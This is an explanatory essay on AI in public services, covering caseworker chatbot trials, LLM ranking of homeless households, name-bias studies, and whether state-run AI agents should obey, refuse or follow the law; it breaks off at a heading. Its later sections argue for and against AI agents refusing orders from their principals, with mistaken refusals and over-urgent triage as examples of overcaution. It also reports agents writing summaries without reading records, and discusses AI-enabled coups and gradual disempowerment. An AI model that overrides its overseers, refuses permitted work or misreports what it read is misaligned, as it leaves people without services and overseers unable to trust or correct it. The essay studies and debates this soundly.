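In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers 45 multiple-choice questions each. Thirty-one answered alone, and 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The questions were hard because the researchers based them on mistakes that state agencies often make. One asked whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment from her income. She can only do so if she is over 60 or disabled.

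The suggestions appeared on the screen as if a chatbot were typing them, but the researchers had chosen them in advance. They had asked language models the questions many times and kept the most helpful correct answer and, where the models had made mistakes, the most plausible wrong one. They varied the chatbot's accuracy from 53 to 100 percent by showing each caseworker between 0 and 21 wrong suggestions. The results therefore show how people respond to a chatbot of a given accuracy, so they remain useful as models improve.

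| Accuracy of the suggestions | Average accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53 to 73% | 57% |
| 80 to 93% | 73% |
| 96 to 100% | 76% |

Guessing would have scored 20 to 25 percent. The caseworkers had four years' experience on average, but only 4 percent were very familiar with the material, and they considered about half of the questions similar to their daily work. The researchers also asked them not to look anything up. At work they can open a manual or ask a colleague, so they presumably give wrong advice less often than in the trial and would benefit less from a chatbot.

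### Wrong suggestions on easy questions

For 35 of the questions, the researchers had both a correct and a wrong suggestion, so they could compare the effects of the two. They classed questions as easy or hard by how many unaided caseworkers got them right.

| Question | Accuracy alone | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
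| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

The last column follows from the others. On an easy question, a correct suggestion raises accuracy by about 10 percentage points and a wrong one lowers it by about 45. The chatbot therefore has to give more than four correct suggestions for every wrong one, or caseworkers would do better without it. On a hard question, caseworkers' accuracy is already so low that wrong suggestions can't reduce it much, so even a chatbot that is often wrong helps.

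The calculation assumes that a suggestion has the same effect whether the chatbot is usually right or usually wrong. The 81 percent figure is rough because there were only four easy questions. The researchers also chose the most plausible wrong answers, and people might reject less plausible ones. A chatbot with 90 percent accuracy, the figure reported for GOV.UK Chat, would pass all three thresholds if it were equally accurate on easy, medium and hard questions.

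An agency could reduce the harm by offering suggestions only on subjects its staff find difficult. Gosciak and colleagues instead suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot at all for the most consequential questions, such as whether someone is eligible. But some of those questions are also the hard ones, where caseworkers need the most help.

### Correct suggestions that caseworkers ignored

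Caseworkers' accuracy rose with the chatbot's until the chatbot was about 80 percent accurate, and then began to fall behind. On hard questions, caseworkers working alone averaged 22 percent. Those with the perfect chatbot averaged 65 percent, though they could have scored 100 percent by accepting every suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues call this shortfall the "AI underreliance plateau" and consider it a much larger problem than the chatbot's wrong suggestions.

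The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Their estimates of a chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its true accuracy (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match), and they agreed with good and bad chatbots about equally often. They reported following about 70 percent of the suggestions. Because they could not tell which ones were wrong, they both over-relied on the chatbots, by accepting some wrong answers, and under-relied on them, by rejecting some correct ones.

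Thirty-seven percent of participants failed an attention check, so some may have been careless, but results were similar among those who passed. The suggestions didn't save time either. Caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question with a suggestion and 38 without, and in real use they would also have to type the question into the chatbot.

Gosciak and colleagues suggest showing caseworkers word-for-word quotations from the official rules so they can check the chatbot's answers, and are studying whether this helps. They also suggest warning caseworkers about the chatbot's limits, but this could make matters worse if it made them distrust correct answers too.

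### Fourteen weeks in real offices

In a separate pilot, 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County had access for 14 weeks to a working chatbot that cites its sources, built by the company Nava. The chatbot scored 85 percent on the trial's multiple-choice questions, but 76 percent on a sample of them that it answered in free text, as it would in an office.

About 65 percent of the caseworkers used the chatbot. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, reports that these users submitted an average of 14 prompts each, or about one a week, and that use declined over time. Use was higher in offices that took in many clients quickly than in those that worked with the same people for months. There were signs that the chatbot made the caseworkers' job less stressful, but the sample was too small to be sure. The evaluation, whose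 lead author works for Nava, also reports that the chatbot improved accuracy by 40 percent. That figure appears to come from the trial with prepared suggestions, where average accuracy rose from 49 to 70 percent, so it does not measure how well the caseworkers advised clients during the pilot.

Conversations with the caseworkers help explain the low use. According to Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025), some checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot the tool existed. Others worried that its rules were out of date, preferred official websites or wanted information about local shelters, which it did not have. Some felt they already knew the answer, which may also explain part of the plateau in the trial, because someone confident in a wrong answer has no reason to accept a correct suggestion.

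The people who liked the chatbot mostly valued its speed. A caseworker quoted on Nava PBC's *Assistive Chatbot* page used to write down students' questions, search for the answers and get back to them later, but can now answer within seconds. This helps the students, though the evaluation did not measure whether the quicker answers were right.

### Colorado: drafting questions about a lost job

The adjudicators in the Colorado trial do decide claims. They handle unemployment insurance, which is mainly for people who lost their jobs through no fault of their own. Someone who quit may still qualify, for example if she had to care for a sick relative. When the claimant and the employer give different accounts, or one of them leaves something out, the adjudicator sends follow-up questions. If a claimant mentions in passing that her workplace was unsafe, the adjudicator has to find out what happened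 and whether it justified quitting.

This exchange can take weeks. Magesh and colleagues watched adjudicators at work and saw that many kept their own standard questions to copy and adapt for each claim. The tool was meant to save them this effort. One language model read the claim and suggested topics. The adjudicator chose among them or typed instructions, and a second model drafted questions for the adjudicator to edit. Both were small versions of Meta's LLaMA-3, because the claims had to stay on the state's own systems. The researchers trained the drafting model on questions by the agency's most experienced adjudicators. A newer, larger model might have done better.

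Eight adjudicators tested the tool on 200 old claims, all from people who had quit their jobs. Each adjudicator handled ten claims a week, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it, and a random draw decided which came first. Every claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. One adjudicator was promoted partway through and did not finish, which left 788 sets of questions.

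Six members of the agency's quality team and senior management then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the one they would rather send. They made 1,598 comparisons, some of which included unedited AI drafts or the questions the agency had originally sent.

Adjudicators finished a draft 4 seconds faster on average with the tool, a difference that could easily be chance. They asked slightly more questions, 4.3 instead of 3.8, which means a little more work for whoever has to answer. In 750 comparisons, the reviewers had no clear preference between drafts written with the tool and those written without it.

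All eight adjudicators nevertheless called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly, but only half thought it saved time. Their comments fit the measurements. On simple claims, the tool quickly confirmed that there was little to ask, but those claims were already quick to handle. On complicated claims, editing the draft took about as much time as the tool had saved.

Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with difficult cases in child welfare. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, they tested language models on a Canadian agency's case notes. The models could help track a family's progress towards its goals, but they missed developments that took a social worker's judgment to recognise, and staff most wanted help with those.

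### Better than the old records, but not than the control group

Without a control group, the Colorado tool would have looked like a success. Its eight users were satisfied. Reviewers preferred the AI's unedited drafts to the questions the agency had originally sent in 54 percent of comparisons, and preferred the original questions in 31 percent. This evidence is only suggestive, since there were 90 comparisons (p = 0.1).

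But adjudicators who worked without AI during the trial also did better than the old records, by 56 percent to 26. Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations. The agency may have picked unusually good adjudicators. The trial also spared them the pressure of a backlog and showed each claim on a clear screen, which may have helped. They may also have taken more care because they knew they were being studied. Any of these would also have improved the drafts written with AI, so comparing those drafts with the old records would have overstated the tool's effect.

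The trial conditions may also have hidden a benefit, because an adjudicator with plenty of time has less use for a draft than a new employee with a hundred claims waiting. Magesh and colleagues expect the tool to be most useful when an agency has to hire many inexperienced people quickly, as unemployment offices did in the pandemic.

Two adjudicators provide some evidence for this. They said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed. Reviewers rated their drafts well below their colleagues' when the two worked without the tool, but the gap disappeared when they used it. AI might therefore make a claimant's result depend less on which official gets the file. But this evidence comes from only two people, whom the researchers grouped together because of their survey answers, so the idea should be tested in a larger trial with new staff.

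Nobody sent the questions to claimants, so the trial also could not show whether the tool would lead to fewer letters, faster payments or more correct decisions.

### When a person in the loop adds accuracy

Governments often promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person checks the AI's output before it takes effect. This worked in Colorado, where adjudicators left the AI's draft unchanged only 22 percent of the time and almost never discarded it, and reviewers clearly preferred the edited drafts. In Los Angeles, however, caseworkers often made a good chatbot's answers worse.

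The difference probably depends on whether staff could check the AI's suggestions. An adjudicator could compare a draft question with the claim on the screen and see that it asked about something the employer had already admitted. A caseworker who did not know the rule on medical travel had nothing in the trial to check a suggestion against. The Dutch tax officials who reviewed flagged files had the same problem, because they did not know why the model had flagged them.

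A reviewer also has to avoid overruling correct answers, and this becomes more important as the AI improves. Suppose an AI system gets 90 of 100 cases right, and the official reviewing them corrects half of the 10 errors but overrules 9 of the 90 correct answers. The review lowers the score from 90 to 86 (90 + 5 − 9). If the system had got only 60 cases right, an official with the same habits would have corrected 20 errors and overruled 6 correct answers, raising the score from 60 to 74.

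The caseworkers in Los Angeles were much less discerning than this official. On the 35 questions with both correct and wrong suggestions, they were right 73 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 18.5 percent when it was wrong. At those rates, they would have scored about 67 percent on these questions with a chatbot that was right 90 percent of the time. With one that was right half the time, they would have scored about 46 percent, slightly worse than the chatbot alone.

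That doesn't mean a chatbot should replace caseworkers. The test questions contained all the relevant facts, whereas caseworkers often have to ask clients for them. Caseworkers can also persuade discouraged people to apply, which a multiple-choice test doesn't measure. But an agency that keeps caseworkers mainly to catch the AI's errors should check whether they can catch them.

To do so, it has to test staff alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same cases, under normal time pressure. Combined accuracy is not enough, because it may be high even if staff approve nearly everything. The agency should include some cases in which it knows the AI is wrong, and count how many errors staff catch and how many correct answers they overrule. It should then follow real claims to see whether wrongful denials and wrongful payments both fall. Surveys of staff can help explain the results, as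 they did in Colorado, but all eight adjudicators there found the tool useful and only half noticed that it wasn't saving time.

### Food stamp agencies that already use AI

Some states use AI to check food stamp cases, with a person making the final decision. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan's system looks for possible mistakes before an official approves a claim. In three months it reviewed 17,500 cases and found $150,000 in potential payment errors, or about $9 per case. Nevada's system gives cases a risk score so staff can check the riskiest first, and West Virginia expects to have the same software fully running by early 2027.

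Michigan has not disclosed how often its system flags a case with nothing wrong. A state spokeswoman said that the official, "not the technology, remains responsible for every eligibility decision". The trials raise the question of how well officials can carry out that responsibility. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that the civil liberties group has asked for evidence that the system works, especially on complicated applications and those from people whose first language is not English. Advocates see little evidence of safeguards in the states adopting such tools, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026).

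Michigan has reason to be careful because an earlier system, MiDAS, wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud in its first two years. The state later reviewed 22,000 of the system's fraud findings, and 93 percent did not involve fraud.

States are also under financial pressure to act on the flags. Under the 2025 tax and spending law, most states with a payment error rate of at least 6 percent will have to cover 5 to 15 percent of the cost of food stamps, which the federal government used to pay in full. USDA (2026) puts the national error rate for fiscal 2025 at 10.62 percent. That rate leaves out wrongful denials, so, as FRAC points out, a state that refused every applicant would have an error rate of zero.

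A Michigan official who overrules a correct flag may therefore add to the payment error rate that costs the state money. If she accepts a wrong flag and refuses an eligible family, that rate does not change, and the new law does not charge the state for the mistake.

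## Tests of language models on cases that rules do not settle

The food stamp questions in the Los Angeles trial had correct answers, but some official decisions do not. If two homeless families qualify for one place in supported housing, the rules may not settle which family gets it. Boston's housing staff used this kind of discretion to favour white tenants. Researchers have begun to test how language models use it.

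### Most vulnerable first or most benefit first

Scarce housing can go to the household in the greatest danger or to the household it would help most. Hospitals often ration treatment the second way. Suppose household A has an 80 percent chance of becoming homeless again if it gets only a shelter bed, and a 70 percent chance if it gets supported housing. For household B, the chances are 40 and 10 percent. A is in greater danger, but supported housing would lower B's risk by 30 percentage points and A's by only 10.

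American federal policy requires homeless services to consider vulnerability. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested which principle language models follow when nobody gives them one. The researchers gave eight models ten pairs of household profiles from St. Louis that 458 members of the public had seen in an earlier experiment. One household in each pair would get long-term housing with support, and the other would get emergency shelter.

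When the models were given only facts such as income, family size and disability, they favoured the higher-risk household in some pairs and the lower-risk one in others, much as people had. When they were given only a prediction of each household's risk of returning to homelessness, their choices became consistent. All but GPT-3.5 favoured the lower-risk household, which the researchers treated as a sign of prioritising results. This is a rough measure, because the lower-risk household does not always gain the most. GPT-3.5 chose the higher-risk household 94 percent of the time, so an agency that replaced it with GPT-4 could have reversed its priorities without anyone deciding to.

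### Ranking real households

For a harder test, Pokharel and colleagues used questionnaires from 1,584 households that had sought help in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024. Language models are unreliable at ranking long lists, so the researchers asked them to compare two households at a time. The 325 single adults alone make 52,650 pairs, and each run covered about 40 percent of them.

A formula then ranked the households from these comparisons. It works like a walk in which each step goes from one household to another that the model preferred. The households where the walker spends the most time rank highest, so a win counts for more when it is against a household that often wins.

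The records were confidential, so the researchers used two small models, Llama-3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, that could run on their own computers. They ran each model twice and compared the rankings with each other and with the VI-SPDAT, a vulnerability score used in St. Louis. A correlation of 1 between two rankings means they have the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order.

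| Rankings compared | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, first and second run | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek, first and second run | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Llama and official score (two runs) | −0.18, −0.19 | −0.07, −0.20 | −0.15, −0.16 |
| DeepSeek and official score (two runs) | 0.12, 0.07 | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.06, 0.04 |

A young person's place in DeepSeek's queue therefore depended almost entirely on which run the agency used. Llama also leaned slightly against the official score, while DeepSeek leaned slightly towards it.

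A ranking that differs from the official score is not necessarily wrong. Critics say the VI-SPDAT is racially biased and predicts poorly. The researchers also asked the models which household should have priority for the better housing without telling them to put the most vulnerable first, so a model that gave more weight to results could reasonably have ranked vulnerable people lower. But that cannot explain why the same model ranked the households so differently the second time.

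The models' rankings were also poor at predicting whom caseworkers had housed. When a single adult who received intensive housing help is compared with one who did not, the official VI-SPDAT score ranks the recipient higher about 69 percent of the time. Llama does so about 62 percent of the time and DeepSeek about 52 percent, barely better than chance. With only 68 recipients, the gap between Llama and the official score could be due to chance. For families and young people, neither the models nor the VI-SPDAT did much better than chance. Caseworkers can depart from the score, and much depends on what housing is vacant that week.

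In a follow-up, *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) looked for another kind of inconsistency, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They tested three small models on the same households and on emergency patients. Llama contradicted itself least within a run, while Qwen gave the most similar rankings from one run to the next. An agency that checked only one kind of consistency could miss a serious problem with the other. Neither check would detect a consistent bias, such as a model always ranking Black families last.

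### Agents with vague instructions

An AI agent has even more freedom when a busy official gives it a vague instruction. In *Read and Ignore* (November 2026), Kozachek and Srivastava created files for four invented public services: a city's participatory budget, a hospital's ward planning, a college's course catalogue and a programme to monitor waterways. The files contained problems that an attentive employee could find, such as a review awaiting a decision or a group getting less than its fair share.

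Ten models worked on these files in 2,400 runs of up to 50 steps each. In three-quarters of the runs, the instruction was open-ended, such as "Do what you want." The agents read the records in 96.9 percent of these runs, but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7 percent. In 1.4 percent, they left a document that contradicted the records.

In the other runs, the researchers asked for a short summary of the files. The agents produced something in 86 percent of these runs but read the records in only 50 percent, so in at least 36 percent they produced something without having read the records.

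The test probably makes agents look more passive than they would be in an office. In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent noted that it needed an instruction. A new employee would have asked the manager for one, but the researchers had given the agent no way to ask.

Another 600 runs used an instruction that a manager might give: "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." Nine of the models named at least one of the problems in 59 percent of their runs but worked on one in only 3 percent. The tenth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked on a problem in 87 percent of its runs, and in 35 percent it wrote a document that contradicted the records. A single wrong budget figure counted as a contradiction, so a model that writes long reports has more chances to fail. An official would still have had to check every report before using it.

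The researchers' university used the test to choose an AI assistant for admissions advice. It picked Mistral Small, one of the least productive models, because nothing the model wrote contradicted the records. That is sensible for admissions, where a wrong answer can mislead an applicant. In a benefits office, however, an agent that reads a file and does nothing may leave a family without money they are owed, and an omission is harder to notice than a wrong figure.

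### What newer models change

Both tests used small or older models, so they are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform. Their results still matter to agencies that must keep records on their own computers, as Colorado did when it tested small Llama models on unemployment claims. Nobody seems to have repeated the St. Louis test with a frontier model, but there are related tests of newer models.

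In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that other researchers had put to 61 American federal judges. A woman was badly hurt in a car that her friend was driving, and the judge had to decide whether the law of Kansas or Nebraska applied. Kansas capped her damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, while Nebraska allowed the full $750,000. In some versions, a fixed rule pointed to the state where the accident happened. In others, a looser standard pointed to the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment's designers took to be the state where both friends lived.

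GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the expected answer every time, while the judges gave it 52 percent of the time and some older models did slightly worse. The instability in St. Louis may therefore be largely a weakness of small models.

But this case had an expected answer, so it mostly tests whether a model follows the law. Posner and Saran acknowledge that some judges may have been using the discretion a standard gives them. They also say that judges may be right to depart from the letter of the law to reach a just result.

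Their earlier paper, *Judge AI* (2026), reveals more about values. It tested an older model, GPT-4o, on an appeal by a convicted war criminal. The model's decisions matched those of human judges most of the time. They differed most when the defendant was sympathetic but precedent supported the conviction, and in those cases the model upheld the conviction every time. A model like that would not be lenient with someone because they were sympathetic, and it might have turned away the patients whom doctors at veterans' hospitals treated by stretching a rule.

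Newer models can also err towards caution. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) gave each chatbot 112 cases at four levels of urgency. GPT-5 recognised all 28 of the most urgent cases, but it put only 45.5 percent of all cases at the right level, and it overstated urgency more often than it understated it. Claude Opus 4.6 missed one of the most urgent cases and put 59.8 percent of all cases at the right level. Caution is reasonable when someone asks whether to see a doctor, but it is much less useful for allocating scarce housing, because applicants still have to be ranked even if nearly all of them are rated urgent.

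### The same email under different names

Human officials set a high standard for language models only if they treat people fairly, and there is good evidence that many do not. For *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services* (2019), Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos emailed 19,079 American school districts, libraries, sheriffs' offices and other local services in the spring of 2015. The emails asked for opening hours or simple information, such as which documents a parent needs to enrol a son in school. They were identical except for the sender's name, which the researchers assigned at random. The names Jake Mueller and Greg Walsh suggested a white man, and DeShawn Jackson and Tyrone Washington suggested a Black man.

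Offices answered 71.7 percent of the emails from white-sounding names and 68.0 percent of those from Black-sounding names. Of the replies to white-sounding names, 74 percent greeted the sender or addressed him by name, compared with 68 percent of the replies to Black-sounding names. The gap in response rates was largest among sheriffs' offices, at 7.4 percentage points, and was also clear at school districts and libraries. Job centres showed no gap, but 731 emails were too few to reliably detect one of average size.

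Officials might have assumed that the Black senders were poorer and would need more help. Six weeks later, Giulietti and colleagues wrote again with a signature identifying the sender as an estate agent, and the gap stayed the same. The gap was also smaller in counties with more Black workers. Both results suggest prejudice rather than a guess about income, though some officials may not have noticed the signature.

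Most people in both groups got a reply, and getting no reply to an email is not the same as being refused a benefit. But a parent who hears nothing may enrol a child late and never learn that someone with a different name got an answer.

### Names and language models

An AI assistant answers every email, so it does not discriminate in who gets a reply, but it could still give some people worse answers. Leaving ethnicity off a form does not prevent this, because a model can often infer it. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) found that models could infer ethnicity from American voters' names with up to 84.7 percent accuracy.

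Tests of whether models act on this information have had mixed results. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) changed only the name on invented job applications, loan requests and medical cases, and collected 7,909 decisions from four models. The few consistent differences were in hiring, where white men's names scored lowest, but they were smaller than the variation between answers to identical requests. By contrast, *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models on short biographies that differed only in the name, and found racial stereotypes in the labels they gave.

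One reason for caution is that models can react to a particular name rather than to the group it suggests. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found no sign that models rated pain lower for people with Black or Hispanic names. One small model rated the pain of "Greg Baker" lower than everyone else's, including that of a second man with a white-sounding name. If the study had used only one white man's name, the researchers could have mistaken this quirk for racial bias. This problem is less likely in the email experiment, because the two white-sounding names had almost identical response rates and both Black-sounding names had lower ones.

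None of these studies tested officials and models on the same cases, so they cannot show which discriminate more. The results for models also apply only to the versions tested, so an agency would have to test again after every upgrade.

### Many biased officials or one biased model

Even if a model made only as many mistakes as officials do, it would be more likely to refuse the same people repeatedly. Suppose 500 of 10,000 people with valid claims, or 5 percent, are wrongly refused. If different officials make unrelated mistakes, and everyone refused applies again to someone else, only about 25 are refused twice. If a single model refuses the 500 because they are paid in cash, it will probably refuse all of them again.

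However, different officials' mistakes are related. In the email experiment, emails from senders with Black-sounding names got fewer replies in all four regions of the country. Someone who meets prejudice at one office may well meet it at the next, so a second official protects people less than the example suggests.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) examines, mainly in hiring, the fear that a single algorithm will shut the same people out everywhere. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without whether employers use one algorithm or many, though sharing one may change who those ten are. If each available algorithm ranks some group last, using only one would completely exclude the group it ranks last, while using several might leave that group's members a chance.

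Their argument about numbers applies well to housing in St. Louis, where the number of places is fixed, but less well to food stamps or Medicaid, which everyone who qualifies can claim. In those programs, a faulty model can refuse everyone with the same unusual circumstances, and nobody else receives the benefit in their place. Uniform mistakes are therefore more dangerous in programs without a fixed number of places.

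Hedden and Raghavan also point out that a single system's discrimination may be easier to find and remove. Researchers needed more than 19,000 emails to measure the gap among American offices, and because they sent each office only one or two, they could not tell which offices were discriminating. An agency can give a model the same file under hundreds of names in an afternoon. If the agency finds a fault, it can correct it for everyone, as states did when software wrongly removed children from Medicaid.

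This advantage depends on someone running the test. Kozachek and Srivastava's test costs about $3 for one model and one set of files, so money is not the main obstacle. But Rystrøm and colleagues examined 1,304 papers on tests for AI agents and found none that met all their criteria for public services, which include realistic official tasks and a measure of fairness. Agencies will have to decide which priorities they want the model to follow, then build such tests from their own cases.

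## Who sets the values of an AI that works for the state

When the rules leave a choice open, an agency can reasonably tell its AI which homeless family to house first. The agency might also give an order that the rules forbid, and people disagree about what the AI should do then. In 2026, a related dispute over the limits an AI company put on the use of its model reached two American courts.

### An order to stop 6,000 payments

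Suppose an AI agent runs a country's housing benefit. A minister suspects fraud among the tenants of one letting agency and orders the AI to stop payments to all 6,000 of them tonight. By law, each tenant must first get a letter giving the reasons and have 30 days to reply. Without the letter, honest tenants will find out that their payments have stopped when they cannot pay the rent.

The four main views differ on what the agent should do, and on what it should do if parliament had first repealed the notice rule.

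| Position | Notice rule in force | Notice rule repealed |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral servant | Points out the problem, then stops the payments if the minister insists | Stops the payments |
| Conscientious official | Refuses if the order is a clear abuse | May still refuse |
| Law-following AI | Refuses until the tenants have had notice | Stops the payments, unless a higher law forbids it |
| Public control | Follows the rules parliament has published for it, which would probably block the order | Stops the payments once parliament has changed those rules |

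### Obeying the elected government

The German sociologist Max Weber thought an ideal official should carry out an order "exactly as if the order agreed with their own convictions" (as worded in Schmitz and Bryson, 2025, *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*). The official may object first, but must obey if the superior insists. Voters can remove a government but not a civil servant, so an official who overrides a minister takes the decision away from the voters. In return for obeying, officials carry little personal blame for what they do in their jobs.

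An agent built on this model would warn the minister about the missing letters and then stop the payments. The model's defenders can say that the tenants can still go to court and that parliament can question the minister.

The main objection is that obedient officials have also carried out abuses. Australian staff followed instructions to raise false debts under Robodebt, which ran for more than four years. Court rulings can also come too late to help much, for example when a tenant is evicted three years before the judgment.

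Weber's position is also less clear than it looks. A follower of Weber could side with the notice rule against the minister, because the minister's order conflicts with a law that the elected parliament passed. Schmitz and Bryson describe the purpose of Weber's model as the faithful implementation of legislation, and they add that officials escape blame only while they stay within the rules that bind them.

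### Why abuses have needed many people

A conscientious official carries out ordinary orders, including ones she disagrees with, but refuses to take part in a clear abuse. The case for building AI to do the same starts from the fact that no ruler can arrest opponents or cut off thousands of tenants alone. If enough soldiers or clerks refuse, such a plan fails, and even one refusal may expose it.

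Suppose 60 clerks each have to stop 100 of the payments, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing and telling a court or a journalist. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. With a single agent that always obeys, that chance is zero. Real clerks hear the same briefing and watch each other, so the actual chance for them would be lower.

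*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies this reasoning to seizures of power. Until now, people planning a coup have needed others to help, or at least not to resist. AI systems loyal to one leader could do the work of people who might have refused. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues) describes a slower danger. States look after their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does most of that work, governments have less reason to listen to citizens, even if nobody intends them harm.

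*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) describes the values the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic argues that illegitimate seizures of power used to require help from many people, that AI could remove this check by replacing them, and that Claude should therefore refuse to help, as some of those people would have.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude compares the model to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should likewise refuse to help with "actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the California Law Review's website, quotes this passage. To judge whether power is legitimate, Anthropic wants Claude to consider whether someone gained it by a fair process, whether courts or voters can still check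 it, and whether its holder acts openly. When Claude refuses, it should do so openly, without deceiving anyone or sabotaging the work. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

If the 6,000 tenants had campaigned against the minister, the order to cut them off would be close to Anthropic's examples of seizing power. A rushed fraud check that skips a required letter is unlawful, but it is hardly a seizure of power. In that case, Claude would have to weigh the harm to the tenants and respect for the law against its general duty to be helpful, so neither the minister nor the tenants could be sure what it would do.

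### Objections to an AI with a conscience

Officials' consciences have a mixed record as a check on the state. Officials' warnings did not stop Robodebt or the Dutch scandal, and Boston's housing staff resisted their orders because they wanted to block racial integration. The best reply is that the check is worth having even if it often fails. Officials who object also leave evidence, such as the Dutch lawyer's memo.

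Schmitz and Bryson cite the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that public services benefit from the variety of their officials' moral outlooks. Officials correct one another, and some question instructions or expose wrongdoing. Many copies of an AI with the same values would not provide this check, however good those values were. Schmitz and Bryson fear that widespread use of AI could reduce the variety of outlooks and leave the civil service less able to resist extreme policies, even lawful ones.

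Another objection is that nobody elected Anthropic. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, questions the company's authority to write a constitution at all. A real constitution protects people by limiting the power of their rulers, whereas Anthropic wrote its document mainly for Claude. The company also needed no vote to revise it. According to an article from the University of Oxford, the 2023 version referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but the current one does not explicitly mention human rights.

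A defender of letting developers set these values can answer that voters don't choose an official's conscience either, and that a developer also makes a choice when it builds a model that obeys every order. Anthropic has at least published its choice, and when an AI refuses a task, the minister can still ask people to do it.

That last point holds only while there are people left to ask. A clerk who refuses an order delays 100 payments until a colleague takes over, while an AI agent that refuses holds up all 6,000. If every ministry uses the same model, the same kind of order will fail everywhere. A refusal copied across the whole government is a form of power, and a mistake in it would affect every office at once, as a uniform bias would.

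The agency could reduce this danger by limiting refusals to clear cases, having the AI pass disputed orders to a named official, and keeping enough staff to carry out lawful orders by hand. Keeping the staff would also restore the original check, because a minister with an abusive order would have to find people willing to carry it out.

### Putting the law above the person in charge

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose a different limit in *Law-Following AI*, also from 2025. They want developers to design AI agents that refuse to break the law even when their principal, the person or organisation they work for, tells them to. Otherwise, they warn, people could use "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their principals but indifferent to the law. They are especially worried about governments using such agents, because human officials risk dismissal or prison if they break the law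 and software does not.

In the example, a law-following agent would leave the payments running and offer to send the 6,000 letters. It would protect the tenants even if the minister sincerely believed they were cheating, but it would protect them far less if parliament repealed the notice rule. Parliament, rather than a company, would set the agent's limits, which answers much of the objection about elections.

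People often disagree about what the law requires. For example, if the law lets the minister stop payments without notice when the evidence of fraud is "urgent", judges could reasonably differ on whether suspicions about one letting agency are enough.

Even an agent that reads the law well would often be wrong when it refused an order, because most orders are lawful. Suppose it gets 1,000 instructions a year, 10 of them unlawful. If it refuses 9 of those 10 and 2 percent of the 990 lawful ones, about 20 of its roughly 29 refusals will be mistakes.

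An agent's mistaken refusals would do less harm if each one went to a government lawyer who could overrule the agent in writing. Most would then cause only a delay, and a named person would be responsible for every disputed order. A delay usually does much less harm than the loss of a home, but not when the agent is wrongly refusing to pay someone.

An AI agent that follows the law would have refused to raise the unlawful debts in Australia's Robodebt scheme. But it would probably have demanded the ruinous repayments in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, because the country's highest administrative court had approved them.

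### Letting parliament write the rules

Under public control, the legislature decides what the AI may do and publishes the rules. This goes further than Bovens and Zouridis proposed for ordinary software.

Parliament could require the housing benefit payment system to reject any order to stop a payment unless the system has a record of a letter sent at least 30 days earlier. It could also require every attempt to bypass this check to be reported to the public auditor. The AI's values would then matter less, because even an AI willing to obey the minister could not stop payments without that record.

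Schmitz and Bryson also want responsibility to lead back to elected representatives. They say governments should keep clear lines of human accountability, make sure staff can verify that the AI works correctly, and introduce it only where the institution can still do its job as well as before. They argue that AI need not make responsibility disappear, and where it does, they blame the people who designed the system and the institution around it.

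Published rules cannot settle every case, and a language model's behaviour also depends on its training, which nobody can read like a set of rules. Parliament could partly address this by publishing test cases along with the rules and requiring agencies to report how the model handled them. A majority in parliament could still repeal the notice rule, and the tenants would then have to rely on the courts or the next election.

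These approaches can work together. The payment system can prevent payments from being stopped without notice, the model can refuse clear abuses, and a lawyer can review disputed orders. The approaches are harder to reconcile when a company sets limits that go beyond the law, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon.

### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

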